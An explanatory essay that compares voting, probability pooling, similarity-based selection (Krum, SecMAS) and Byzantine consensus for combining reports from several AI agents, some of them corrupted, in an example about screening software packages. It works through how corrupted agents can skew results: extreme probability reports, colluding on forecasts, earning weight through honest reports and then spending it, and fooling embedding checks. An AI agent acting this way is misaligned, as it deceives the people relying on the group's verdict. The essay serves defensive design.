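Weaker models gained more. On MMLU, five agents running on the small model Phi-4 scored 60.0% by majority vote, compared with 55.0% for one agent. With the GPT-5-mini judge, they scored 68.4%. But GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on its own, so asking it directly would have worked better. Using a judge also brings back the problem that a single agent can decide the outcome.

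Bilgin and colleagues included no corrupted agents. For the strongest model they tested, the five methods differed by no more than about one point on any dataset with five agents. A company using similar agents could therefore choose among these methods mainly for their resistance to attack, with little loss of accuracy. Consensus lets one agent prolong every debate by refusing to agree, and a well-written false argument can mislead a judge. A majority of blind votes avoids both problems, and its margin shows how many corrupted agents the result can withstand.

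## Pooling probabilities

A vote shows which answer an agent favours but not how sure it is. An agent that found code for stealing passwords and an agent with a vague suspicion each cast one vote for "unsafe". If the agents report probabilities instead, the company can *pool* them, or combine them into one probability. As in the Delphi example, the company blocks the package if the pooled probability that it is malicious is at least 50%.

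### Averages and evidence

The *linear pool* averages the reported probabilities. The *logarithmic pool* averages their log-odds and converts the result to a probability. Suppose one agent reports 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and another reports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The linear pool is 70%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, because averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the square root of 1 × 9, which gives odds of 3 to 1.

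Full Bayesian updating treats the reports themselves as evidence. It asks how much more likely this exact set of reports would be if the package were malicious than if it were safe. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, note that this requires an account of every dependence between the experts' opinions, and that the general problem is computationally intractable. It becomes easy if the agents' evidence is independent once we fix whether the package is malicious. Let *ℓ*₀ be the log-odds before anyone looks at the package, and *ℓᵢ* the log-odds that agent *i* reports. Then:

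pooled log-odds = *ℓ*₀ + (*ℓ*₁ − *ℓ*₀) + … + (*ℓₙ* − *ℓ*₀)

Each bracket is the evidence that one agent found, and the formula adds it all up.

These methods suit different assumptions about what the agents share. The linear pool is right if one agent has all the useful information and the company doesn't know which one. The logarithmic pool treats the reports as several readings of the same evidence, so it averages them and counts the evidence once. The sum treats each report as separate evidence.

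Suppose 10% of packages are malicious. Nine agents find nothing informative and report 10%, while the tenth opens an installation script and reports 99.9%. Adding up the evidence gives 99.9%, because the other nine agents have no evidence to add. The linear pool gives 19%, the logarithmic pool 22% and the median 10%. Now suppose half of all packages are malicious, and all ten agents report 80% after reading the same suspicious file. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%. Adding up the evidence gives odds of more than a million to one, because it counts the same file ten times.

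Neyman (2024) makes the same point with medical tests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats two positive results as independent will be too sure they have the disease.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) measures how much depends on this assumption when there are two honest experts. A pooling rule's *regret* is its extra expected squared error compared with an ideal aggregator that knows exactly how the experts' evidence is related. When the evidence is independent in the sense above, a formula based on log-odds has a worst-case regret just under 0.0226, and no rule can do better than about 0.0225. When the evidence may be related in any way, always answering 50% has a worst-case regret of 0.25, and no rule can do better.

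### Pooling before or after new evidence

After the agents report, the company might learn that someone recently took over the publisher's account. Suppose this is four times as likely for a malicious package as for a safe one. The company can pool the reports and then multiply the odds that the package is malicious by four, or it can multiply each agent's odds by four and then pool them. A pooling rule that gives the same result both ways is *externally Bayesian*.

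The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether agents update on a new fact before or after pooling. Suppose two agents report 50% and 90%, and the new fact multiplies the odds by 4. Pooling first gives odds of 3 to 1, which the new fact raises to 12 to 1, or 92.3%. Updating first gives odds of 4 to 1 and 36 to 1, which also pool to 12 to 1, since the square root of 4 × 36 is 12. The results match because the new fact adds the same amount to every agent's log-odds, and therefore to their average. The linear pool gives 90.3% if pooling comes first and 88.6% if updating comes first.

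This property has some practical value because an attacker or a careless designer could exploit a rule whose result depends on the order of these steps. On a yes-or-no question, the median has the property too, because adding the same amount to every agent's log-odds moves the median by that amount. Genest's 1984 theorem singles out the logarithmic pool by also assuming unanimity (the pool returns any opinion all the agents share) and some regularity conditions.

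### Two corrupted agents against each rule

Suppose the package is malicious and the eight honest agents each report 80%. The two corrupted agents want the company to install it. The table shows the pooled probability when both report 1% and when both report 0.01%.

| Rule | Both report 1% | Both report 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 64% | 64% |
| Logarithmic pool | 55% | 32% |
| Sum of log-odds, starting from 50% | 87% | 0.07% |
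| Median | 80% | 80% |
| Truncated mean, dropping two at each end | 80% | 80% |

The more extreme lie hardly changes the linear pool, but it lowers the logarithmic pool to 32%, which is below 50%, so the company installs the package. The sum of log-odds fails worst. It is ten times the average log-odds here, so it falls on the same side of 50% as the logarithmic pool. But it gives a probability of only 0.07%, which makes the company almost certain that a malicious package is safe. A cautious company that blocked anything with a 5% chance of being malicious would block the package at 32% but install it at 0.07%.

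In the linear pool, each agent's report lies between 0% and 100% and counts for 1/*n* of the result, so *f* corrupted agents can move the result by at most *f*/*n*. That limit is 20 percentage points here, and adding honest agents lowers it.

The logarithmic pool also divides each agent's contribution by *n*, but log-odds have no lower limit. To pull eight reports of 80% down to 50%, two corrupted agents must each report odds of 256 to 1 against, or about 0.4%. A single corrupted agent could pull nine honest reports of 80% down to 50% by reporting about 0.0004%. A report of exactly 0% forces the pool to 0%, unless another agent reports 100%, which makes the result undefined. Adding log-odds has the same flaw, and it doesn't divide the contributions by *n*.

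The company could limit the damage by treating any report below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%. The two corrupted agents could then move the logarithmic pool no lower than 55% and no higher than 88%. But an honest agent with conclusive evidence couldn't express it fully.

A truncated mean discards the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest. If *k* is at least *f*, the result lies within the range of the honest reports. A corrupted report below all the honest ones could remain only if *k* other corrupted reports were lower, and there aren't enough corrupted agents for that. The eight honest risk scores in the section on voting ran from 55 to 85. By adding their own scores, two corrupted agents can put the ordinary average anywhere from 55.2 to 75.2, but the truncated mean only between 64.5 and 72.8. Truncation would also discard the 99.9% from the agent that opened the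 installation script.

### A game against nature

Judges in some sports drop the highest and lowest scores. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that this is the best possible rule in one setting. Each of ten experts gives a yes-or-no report, and the aggregator turns the reports into a probability. All honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. The corrupted experts know the truth and every honest report, and they can collude.

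Guo and Kong treat the problem as a game. The designer picks a rule, then "nature" picks how the honest experts' errors are related and what strategy the corrupted experts use, to maximize the rule's regret. Regret is the rule's expected loss minus that of an ideal aggregator that sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. Loss is the distance between the rule's probability and the truth, which counts as 0 or 1.

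With the running example's numbers, and half of all packages malicious, the proof is short. Nature picks this relationship:

| Package | Honest "unsafe" votes | How often | Total after the corrupted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 60% | 8 |
| Malicious | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| Safe | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Safe | 0 | 60% | 2 |

Each honest agent is still right 70% of the time. The ideal aggregator can always tell safe packages from malicious ones, because each count of honest votes occurs with only one kind of package. The corrupted agents vote "safe" on malicious packages and "unsafe" on safe ones, so the company sees a total of either eight or two for both kinds, and no rule can get its error rate below 40%.

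The truncated mean never does worse than that. With two votes dropped at each end, it gives "unsafe" a probability of (*x* − 2)/6 when *x* agents vote for it, or 0 if *x* is below two and 1 if *x* is above eight. On malicious packages, the honest agents cast 5.6 "unsafe" votes on average, no matter how their errors are related. At worst the corrupted agents add none, so the rule gives the right answer an average probability of at least (5.6 − 2)/6, or 60%. The same argument applies to safe packages.

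Dropping the right number of votes matters. These are the largest expected errors for the same ten agents, two of them corrupted:

| Votes dropped at each end | Largest expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 44% |
| 1 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 (majority vote, with a coin toss for ties) | 60% |

The gain over a plain average is modest. A company loses more by overestimating the number of corrupted agents than by underestimating it. Majority voting does badly here because the honest agents may split four to four on most packages, which lets the two corrupted agents decide the result.

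The regret depends on the share of corrupted agents, so it is the same for two in ten as for 20 in 100. Extra honest agents don't help when they can all err together. In the example, the regret rises from 30% with no corrupted agents to 40% when a fifth are corrupted, and reaches 50% at two-sevenths. Beyond that share, the best rule ignores the agents and always gives the same answer.

If the loss is squared error, the best rule gives less extreme probabilities. With the example's numbers, they stay between 40% and 60%, even when all ten agents agree. The rule also requires the company to know how accurate the agents are. Without that knowledge, the best rule is to ignore the agents and report the share of packages that are malicious.

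Guo and Kong give a randomized version for a company that needs a decision instead of a probability. It drops *k* votes for each answer and follows one of the remaining votes at random, a variation on random dictatorship. After a six-to-four vote for "unsafe", four "unsafe" votes and two "safe" votes remain, so the company blocks the package with probability two-thirds. This rule has the best worst case, but it is less accurate in more favorable conditions. If two agents are corrupted and the honest agents' errors are independent, majority voting is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the randomized rule.

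Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 honest image classifiers, adding corrupted ones that always opposed the honest majority. The randomized rule and majority voting both reached about 96% accuracy. The honest classifiers were individually accurate, so their majority was rarely narrow enough for the corrupted ones to overturn.

### When reports carry more information

The proof covers yes-or-no reports. Guo and Kong show that combining reports works much less well if agents can report any probability. Suppose one honest agent knows the truth and reports 100% or 0%, while the other honest agents know nothing and report 50%. A single corrupted agent can report the opposite of the informed one. The company then sees one 100%, one 0% and 50% from everyone else, whichever kind of package it has. No rule can do better than answering 50%, and adding uninformed honest agents does not help.

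The truncated mean still keeps the result within the range of the honest reports, but that range now runs from 50% to the truth, so it gives little protection. To tell the informed agent from the liar, the company needs evidence besides the numbers, such as checked quotations from the code.

More than two outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose the agents divide their probability between "safe", "careless" and "malicious". Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, mainly studies programs that set prices on cryptocurrency exchanges, but carries the mathematics over to opinion pools. Feys's theorem states that with at least three outcomes and at least two agents, no pool can meet all of these conditions:

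- It is externally Bayesian.
- If all agents report the same probabilities, the pool returns them.
- Swapping two agents' reports doesn't change the result.
- A small change in the reports produces only a small change in the result.
- The result depends on the reports.
- No agent can bring the result closer to its own opinion by misreporting. Feys measures closeness by comparing the ratios between the outcomes' probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

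The proof first uses Genest's theorem to conclude that the pool must be logarithmic, then shows that an agent can manipulate any such pool. For example, if nine agents report 80% on a yes-or-no question and the tenth believes 60%, an honest report from the tenth gives a pool of 78%. By reporting 0.022% instead, the tenth agent can move the pool to its own belief of 60%.

The first step relies on Genest's regularity conditions. Without them, the six conditions above are not quite enough, because a rule based on medians also meets them. This rule takes the median of the agents' log-ratios between "safe" and "careless", and separately the median of their log-ratios between "malicious" and the geometric mean of the other two outcomes. New evidence moves both medians by the right amount, and no agent can bring either one closer to its own opinion by misreporting. A further condition, which Feys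 explicitly imposes on the exchange programs, excludes this rule by requiring the pooled ratio between two outcomes to depend only on the agents' ratios between those two. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about logarithmic pools and the conditions that force a designer to use one.

The theorem doesn't apply to the package example when the only outcomes are "safe" and "malicious". Feys proves that a median of log-odds is then both fair and strategyproof in this sense. As with voting, a corrupted agent can still push towards its target.

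### Confidence as a weight

The company may want to give some agents more influence than others. In a weighted linear pool, corrupted agents can move the result by at most their combined share of the weight. In a logarithmic pool, each agent's weight multiplies its log-odds, so there is still no limit on how far corrupted agents can push the pooled log-odds.

The logarithmic pool also gives confident agents more influence, even without explicit weights. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give the example of two experts who report 0.1% and 50%. The logarithmic pool of these reports is about 3%, while the linear pool is about 25%. They consider the lower figure sensible if the experts are *calibrated*, so that, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated expert who reports 0.1% must have strong evidence, while a report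 of 50% provides none. But a corrupted agent can state any confidence it likes. Consensus methods that weight language models by their stated confidence have the same weakness.

Calibration also matters when the company learns weights from past results. Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm that adjusts the weights of a logarithmic pool after each outcome. Over many questions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights, provided the experts are at least roughly calibrated. Without that condition, no algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose there are two experts, and the one with more weight assigns a tiny probability to something that then happens. The loss on that question can be too large to recover, even if the other expert is perfect from then on.

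### Scoring agents for accuracy

To build a track record, the company needs a way to score probabilities. Suppose an agent's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An agent that believes an event is 70% likely then expects a score of 0.58 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%, so the score encourages exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* gives an agent its highest expected score for reporting what it believes. The best-known one is Brier's quadratic rule. If *p* is the reported probability, the score is 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 1 − 2*p*² if it doesn't. Under this rule, the same agent expects 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

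Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper scoring rule has a matching pool, the one that guarantees the largest improvement in score over following an expert picked at random. The quadratic rule matches the linear pool. The logarithmic rule, which scores an expert by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, matches the logarithmic pool. The choice between them depends on how much small probabilities matter. The logarithmic rule treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, which is useful if the difference is real but otherwise lets a lying expert influence the pooled probability more.

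Proper scoring rules rely on agents acting separately. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes how three forecasters can profit by colluding. They believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they report honestly under the quadratic rule, their scores add up to 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 60%, the totals are 2.52 and 1.92. They gain 0.14 in total whether or not it rains, and can share it so that each is better off.

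The collusion hides their disagreement, which might have led the company to ask more experts, and it makes their individual track records meaningless. Neyman and Roughgarden designed a payment rule that prevents such risk-free gains. It subtracts a large multiple of the score that the other experts' average would earn, and adds a term based on the probability those experts gave to the actual outcome. A group's total payment then depends only on the average of its members' reports, and any change to that average lowers the total under at least one outcome. The group may still find a change that it expects to be profitable.

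In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) tries to close that gap by pairing experts at random and paying each one its own score minus its partner's. The proof covers each expert's individual earnings, so the protection is incomplete if colluders can share what they earn. Suppose the three rain forecasters belong to a panel of ten. Each has a seven-in-nine chance of being paired with an outsider, so averaged over the possible pairings, the group keeps seven-ninths of its 0.14 gain whether or not it rains.

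A corrupted agent may not care about payment, but it has a reason to want a good score if that gives it more weight. Three agents that secretly averaged their estimates would score better as a group than they would have with their separate estimates. A properly enforced blind round prevents this.

### Earning weight and spending it

Corrupted agents can build up a good record and exploit it in a pool, just as in a weighted vote. Suppose the two corrupted agents have each earned a quarter of the total weight, and the eight honest agents share the other half. When the attacker's own package arrives, the honest agents report 80%. The corrupted agents can then pull either pool below 50% by reporting slightly less than 20%. With equal weights, they would have had to report less than 0.4% to pull the logarithmic pool below 50%, and no report would have been low enough for the linear pool. A 0.4%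 report might also have made someone suspicious, whereas one near 20% looks like ordinary disagreement.

The agents can do this without breaking any scoring rule, because every report before the last one is honest and earns its score. The company can reduce their weight only after it discovers that the package was malicious. If the malware works quietly, the company may never find out, in which case the agents keep their weight and can use it again.

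Truncation doesn't help once the weights are this unequal. To be safe, a weighted truncated mean would have to discard as much weight at each end as the corrupted agents hold. Here they hold half the total, so nothing would remain. The company has to cap the weights before they become this unequal. With the cap suggested for votes, which is twice an honest agent's weight, the linear pool can't fall below 53% when the honest agents report 80%. Random checks like those of Abedini and colleagues would also help, especially if they use difficult packages whose true status the company already knows.

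## Picking the answer that most others resemble

Votes and pooled probabilities need answers in a fixed form, so they can't combine ten free-text reports on what the package does and what risks it carries. A summarizer can, but a single report may sway it. Another option is to output the report that many of the others resemble. A program can measure the resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each report into a list of numbers called a *vector*.

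### Krum and the geometric median

The idea comes from machine learning with untrusted workers. Many computers can train one model together, each using its own data and sending a server a vector of proposed changes. If the server averages the vectors, a single corrupted worker can move the average anywhere by sending large enough numbers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proposed Krum, a rule that adopts one worker's vector instead. With *n* workers, of which up to *f* may be corrupted, Krum adds up the squared distances from each vector to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the vector with the smallest total. According to *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3, so a group of ten can include up to three corrupted workers.

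Krum may still pick a corrupted vector, but the 2017 proof shows that such a vector must lie close to uncorrupted ones, so adopting it does limited harm.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A distant vector pulls on it no harder than a near one, so a corrupted minority can't drag it arbitrarily far. But the median usually matches none of the inputs, and no reliable method can turn it back into a report. Rules for text therefore tend to choose an existing answer near the centre, as *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) does. Some evidence supports choosing a central answer even when nobody attacks. On a set of mathematics problems, *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) found that answers near the centre tended to be better and those at the edge much less reliable.

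### SecMAS step by step

Wang and colleagues, at Duke University, adapted Krum to text in a rule named SecMAS. For ten reports, of which at most two are corrupted, it works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each report into a vector.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. For each report, the program finds the *n* − *f* − 2 most similar other reports, which here means six, and adds up those six similarities.
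4. The report with the highest total becomes the output, word for word.

The number of neighbours limits what colluders can gain by resembling each other. Suppose there are eight honest reports and two corrupted ones, and each report has six neighbours. An honest report's neighbours can all be honest. A corrupted report can have only one corrupted neighbour, so at least five of its neighbours must be honest.

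Suppose two of ten reports are corrupted. Every pair of honest reports has a similarity of 0.8, while the corrupted reports are identical to each other and have a similarity of 0.5 to the honest ones. If the rule scored each report by its similarity to its nearest neighbour alone, a corrupted report would win by 1.0 to 0.8. If the rule adds up the similarities to the six nearest neighbours, each honest report scores 4.8 and each corrupted one scores 1 + (5 × 0.5), or 3.5. To win, the corrupted reports would need a similarity of more than 0.76 to five honest reports, which is almost as close as the honest reports are to each other. Counting all nine other reports would cause a different problem, because an honest report's score would depend partly on how much it resembled the corrupted ones.

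### Six rules under attack

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 100 tasks each in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, each group with a different role. The agents ran on a random mix of six models, including GPT-5.6 models and open ones. For each task, the researchers corrupted two agents in one group. They compared SecMAS with five other rules: a plain summary, a summary made after filtering out suspicious reports, two rules that select the most confident answer, and DecentLLMs, which selects the answer that a panel of evaluators scores highest.

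In its hardest setting, the attacker did not know the honest answers, the aggregation rule or the model that applied the rule. Against the plain summary, it still made the final answer wrong in 61% of cases on the news tasks, and obtained the particular false answer it wanted in 49%. Filtering the reports first helped only a little, and the attacker still made the answer wrong in 44% to 51% of cases across the five areas.

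With SecMAS, no attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases in any area, even when the attacker knew everything and tailored its answers to the rule. The success rate also stayed very low when three of the ten agents were corrupted. Without an attack, SecMAS's final answers were about as close to the reference answers as those from the other rules.

### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − *ε* to the correct answer. The selected answer, even if it comes from a corrupted agent, then has a similarity to the correct answer of more than 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

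*C* = 1 + 2√[(*n* − *f* − 2) / (*n* − 2*f* − 1)]

For ten agents and *f* = 2, *C* is about 3.19 and *C*² about 10.2, so the selected answer may be ten times as far from the truth as the honest ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know how many agents are corrupted set *f* to *n*/2 − 1. With ten agents, that makes *f* four and raises *C*² to 25.

| Honest answers fall short of 1 by at most | Guaranteed similarity, *f* = 2 | Guaranteed similarity, *f* = 4 |
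|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | None |
| 0.10 | None | None |

Even a positive guarantee may allow a wrong answer. In the Duke tests, the false answers the attacker wanted had a similarity of about 0.3 to the answers the systems gave without an attack. The guarantee rules out answers like these only if it stays above 0.3, which requires honest answers to fall short by less than about 0.07.

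Honest free-text answers probably vary more than that. In the Duke tests, the systems' final answers fell short by about 0.2 without any attack, although the agents' answers to individual subtasks may have been closer. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured how far honest agents' explanations lay from their common centre. The median distance corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.14.

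Another result from the Duke tests also suggests that the theorem doesn't explain the rule's success. The rule held when it counted six neighbours, but became vulnerable when Wang and colleagues set *f* to one and left two agents corrupted, which made it count seven. The theorem can't account for this difference, because its proof works just as well with seven. Each honest report has exactly seven others that are honest, and *C*² would even be slightly lower, at 9.99.

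The claim that SecMAS is secure therefore depends on the experiments. They are fairly strong evidence, since they included attacks designed for this rule. But they come from one study with one embedding model, and all the agents in a group had the same role and subtask, so their honest answers could be expected to agree. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed where honest answers vary a lot in quality.

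### Similar texts with opposite verdicts

Krum's guarantee is less useful for text than for training. A vector close to the honest ones is usually good enough for one step of training, but a report can be close to the honest ones and still reach the opposite verdict. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

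*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way embedding models learn to represent words by their contexts, since opposites appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple negation test. SecMAS worked in the Duke tests despite this weakness, but the false answers the attacker wanted there differed substantially from the truth. In the package example, the company can avoid the problem by asking for the verdict in a separate field. A program would count the verdicts, then compare only the reports that gave the most common one.

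A corrupted agent could still vote with the majority and give false reasons, for example by blaming the wrong file. Xu and colleagues studied this kind of attack and found that the typical honest explanation lay about 30 degrees from the centre, with a tenth of honest explanations beyond 57 degrees. The median corrupted explanation lay between 33 and 49 degrees, depending on the attack, so any cutoff that excluded the corrupted explanations would also exclude many honest ones. With the cutoff set to reject 5% of honest explanations, the embedding model caught at most 8% of the corrupted ones. A simpler comparison of the words caught 38% to 80%.

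The answer format mattered more than the embedding model. When Xu and colleagues made the agents use a stricter format, the spread of honest answers shrank about twentyfold, while the corrupted answers were as far off as before. For the package reports, a stricter format could have fixed fields for the file, the line and the behaviour found there. This would make similarity a more useful test, but agents would have less room to report something the form's designer hadn't expected.

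### Scoring each answer instead

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer and evaluator agents score the answers instead of comparing them with each other. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, on matters such as invented facts, faulty logic and failure to follow the instructions. The five scores form a vector, and the geometric median combines the vectors from all the evaluators. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

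On 100 difficult exam questions, this method chose the right answer 71 times. Two voting methods in which a leader proposes an answer scored 64 and 50, but Jo and Park simulated these by assuming the leader's answer ranked a third or halfway down the list, so the comparison doesn't show much. In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators kept a corrupted worker's answer from winning when there were up to six corrupted evaluators, but not when there were seven. That answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, which made it easy for the honest evaluators to mark down.

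The honest evaluators were less reliable at catching ordinary mistakes. In the same example, they ranked a wrong answer fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct answers. It scored 83.0 out of 100, compared with 88.2 for the winner.

With DecentLLMs, the attacker in the Duke tests made the final answer wrong in 47% to 54% of cases when it knew least and in 90% to 94% when it knew everything. The geometric median limits the influence of dishonest evaluators, but the attacker in these tests controlled answers, not evaluators. If a false answer persuades most of the honest evaluators, the median will reflect their mistake. SecMAS avoids this because it never uses a model to judge whether an answer is convincing.

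### The honest outlier

The main objection to similarity rules is that an honest agent's report may differ from the rest because the agent saw different evidence. Suppose again that one agent opens the installation script and finds the malicious code, while the other nine report that the package is safe. If the nine reports have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.6 to the tenth, each of the nine scores 5.4 and the tenth scores 3.6, so SecMAS outputs one of the nine. With these similarities, the tenth report would lose for any choice of *f*, because the rule can't distinguish a report that is unusual because it is false from one that is unusual because its author saw different evidence.

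The same problem occurs in machine learning. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) showed that Krum and similar rules can fail even without corrupted workers if the workers have different kinds of data. If about half the workers hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, the true average is near 0, but Krum outputs +1 or −1, neither of which represents the whole group. In one experiment without corrupted workers, Krum's accuracy was 98.0% when the workers had similar data and 89.9% when they didn't. When a fifth of the workers were corrupted and imitated honest ones, its accuracy was 90.4% with similar data and 37.3% without.

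*When Latent Agents Lie* provides some evidence from language models. It tested a small model on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent held different facts. A majority vote among agents working separately was right on 12 tasks. When the agents sent short statements to a coordinator that wrote the answer, the team was right on 15, which is a small difference. The stronger evidence comes from a separate run, in which the coordinator was right on 16 tasks. On seven of these, removing at least one of the agents, depending on which was chosen, made the answer wrong. A rule that discards unusual contributions could easily discard the one the team needs. The study did not test a similarity rule on these tasks, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

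The company can reduce this risk by using the similarity scores to decide what to check as well as what to output. The lowest-scoring report may come from an attacker or from the only agent that opened the right file, and either is worth investigating. If the report quotes the malicious lines, a program can confirm that they are in the package.

### What selecting one report leaves out

Picking one report loses information even when all the reports are honest and correct, because the chosen report may leave out facts that only other agents found.

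Merging can also correct mistakes. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) had a model write a new answer after reading several attempts at each question. The new answer differed from the majority vote on 5% to 7% of questions, and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions it was right although every attempt was wrong, which no selection rule can achieve. But *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites findings that merged answers often copy one of the inputs, and reports that selection can do as well as merging. Its selector is a model that reads and compares the answers, so that result is little evidence about choosing by similarity alone.

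MultiKrum, a compromise from machine learning, averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of adopting one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that people often prefer it to Krum because it performs better, and give the first proof that it is robust. The text equivalent would be to give a summarizer the three or four highest-scoring reports, much like the clustering defences for summarizers. The summary could then include facts from several reports, and fewer corrupted reports would reach the summarizer. But one might still get through, and whoever controls the summarizer could again write anything.

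## Reaching agreement with no trusted centre

Every rule so far needs someone to collect the answers and apply it. If several organizations run the ten agents, they may not trust any one organization to do this. Each agent could send its answer to all the others and apply the rule itself. But this works only if the honest agents start from the same ten answers, and a corrupted agent can tell some honest agents "safe" and others "unsafe". When the vote is close, some will then count a majority for installing the package while others count a majority against.

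This is a *Byzantine fault*, in which a participant may behave arbitrarily. The commitments from the section on Delphi don't prevent it by themselves, because they require a public place where every agent sees the same fingerprints.

### One traitor among three

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described generals who surround a city, communicate only by messenger, and have to settle on one plan although some of them are traitors. They reduced this to a smaller problem, in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

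- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In the package example, each agent takes a turn as commander, and its "order" is its verdict. After ten turns, every honest agent has the same list of verdicts.

One traitor among three participants makes agreement impossible if messages are unsigned. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "The commander told me to retreat." The first lieutenant has to attack, because the commander is loyal.

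Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports the order to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so it attacks. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys its order and retreats, so two loyal lieutenants do different things. Further messages don't help if the traitor keeps lying consistently. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains that when two participants accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust.

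A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants exchange their orders honestly, so they all have the same three orders and reach the same result.

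With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on what the others say they heard, and the number of messages grows quickly. For ten agents and up to three traitors, the 1982 method takes 3,609 messages to distribute one agent's verdict. Later protocols need far fewer, but *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)* (Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the worst-case communication of any deterministic protocol grows at least with the square of the number of participants. Going from ten agents to 100 therefore multiplies this minimum by about 100.

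### Why three faults require ten agents

In general, *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. This follows from counting how many agents two groups must have in common.

A *quorum* is the number of matching votes a protocol needs before it acts. If *f* of the *n* agents are corrupted, the quorum *q* cannot be larger than *n* − *f*, because otherwise the corrupted agents could block every decision by staying silent.

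The quorum also has to be large enough to prevent contradictory decisions. Any two groups of *q* agents share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If all the shared members were corrupted, they could vote "safe" in one group and "unsafe" in the other. At least one shared member must therefore be honest, which requires:

2*q* − *n* > *f*

Substituting the largest possible quorum, *n* − *f*, gives *n* > 3*f*.

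Ten agents can therefore tolerate three faults with a quorum of seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four agents, so at least one shared agent is honest and won't vote for both outputs. With four corrupted agents, the protocol could wait for at most six votes, because the corrupted agents might not vote. Two groups of six may share just two agents, and both could be corrupted. The running example has only two corrupted agents, but it still needs a quorum of seven, because they could be the only two agents shared by two groups of six.

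Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this arithmetic into a protocol fast enough for ordinary use. With ten agents, it works roughly as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, sends a proposal to the others.
2. The agents tell each other which proposal they received. An agent continues only when seven of them, including itself and the leader, support the same one.
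3. It then announces that it is ready to commit, and acts once it has seven matching announcements, including its own.
4. The company accepts a result when four agents report it, because at least one of the four must be honest.

The second exchange of messages preserves a decision when the leader changes. A leader can stall the process but can't make honest agents commit to different proposals. If the leader appears to have failed, the other agents replace it. Castro and Liskov used the protocol to run a file service on several computers, and the service was 3% slower than a standard one on a single computer.

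### Signatures and delays

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it. In the three-person example, if the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can tell it is a traitor when they compare orders. They can both follow a fallback rule, such as retreating. A traitorous lieutenant can't invent an order, because it can't forge the commander's signature.

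Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let honest agents agree on one sender's message no matter how many agents are corrupt. Combining everyone's answers is harder, because a corrupt majority can outvote the honest agents. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the minimum with signatures as 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so a group of ten can tolerate four.

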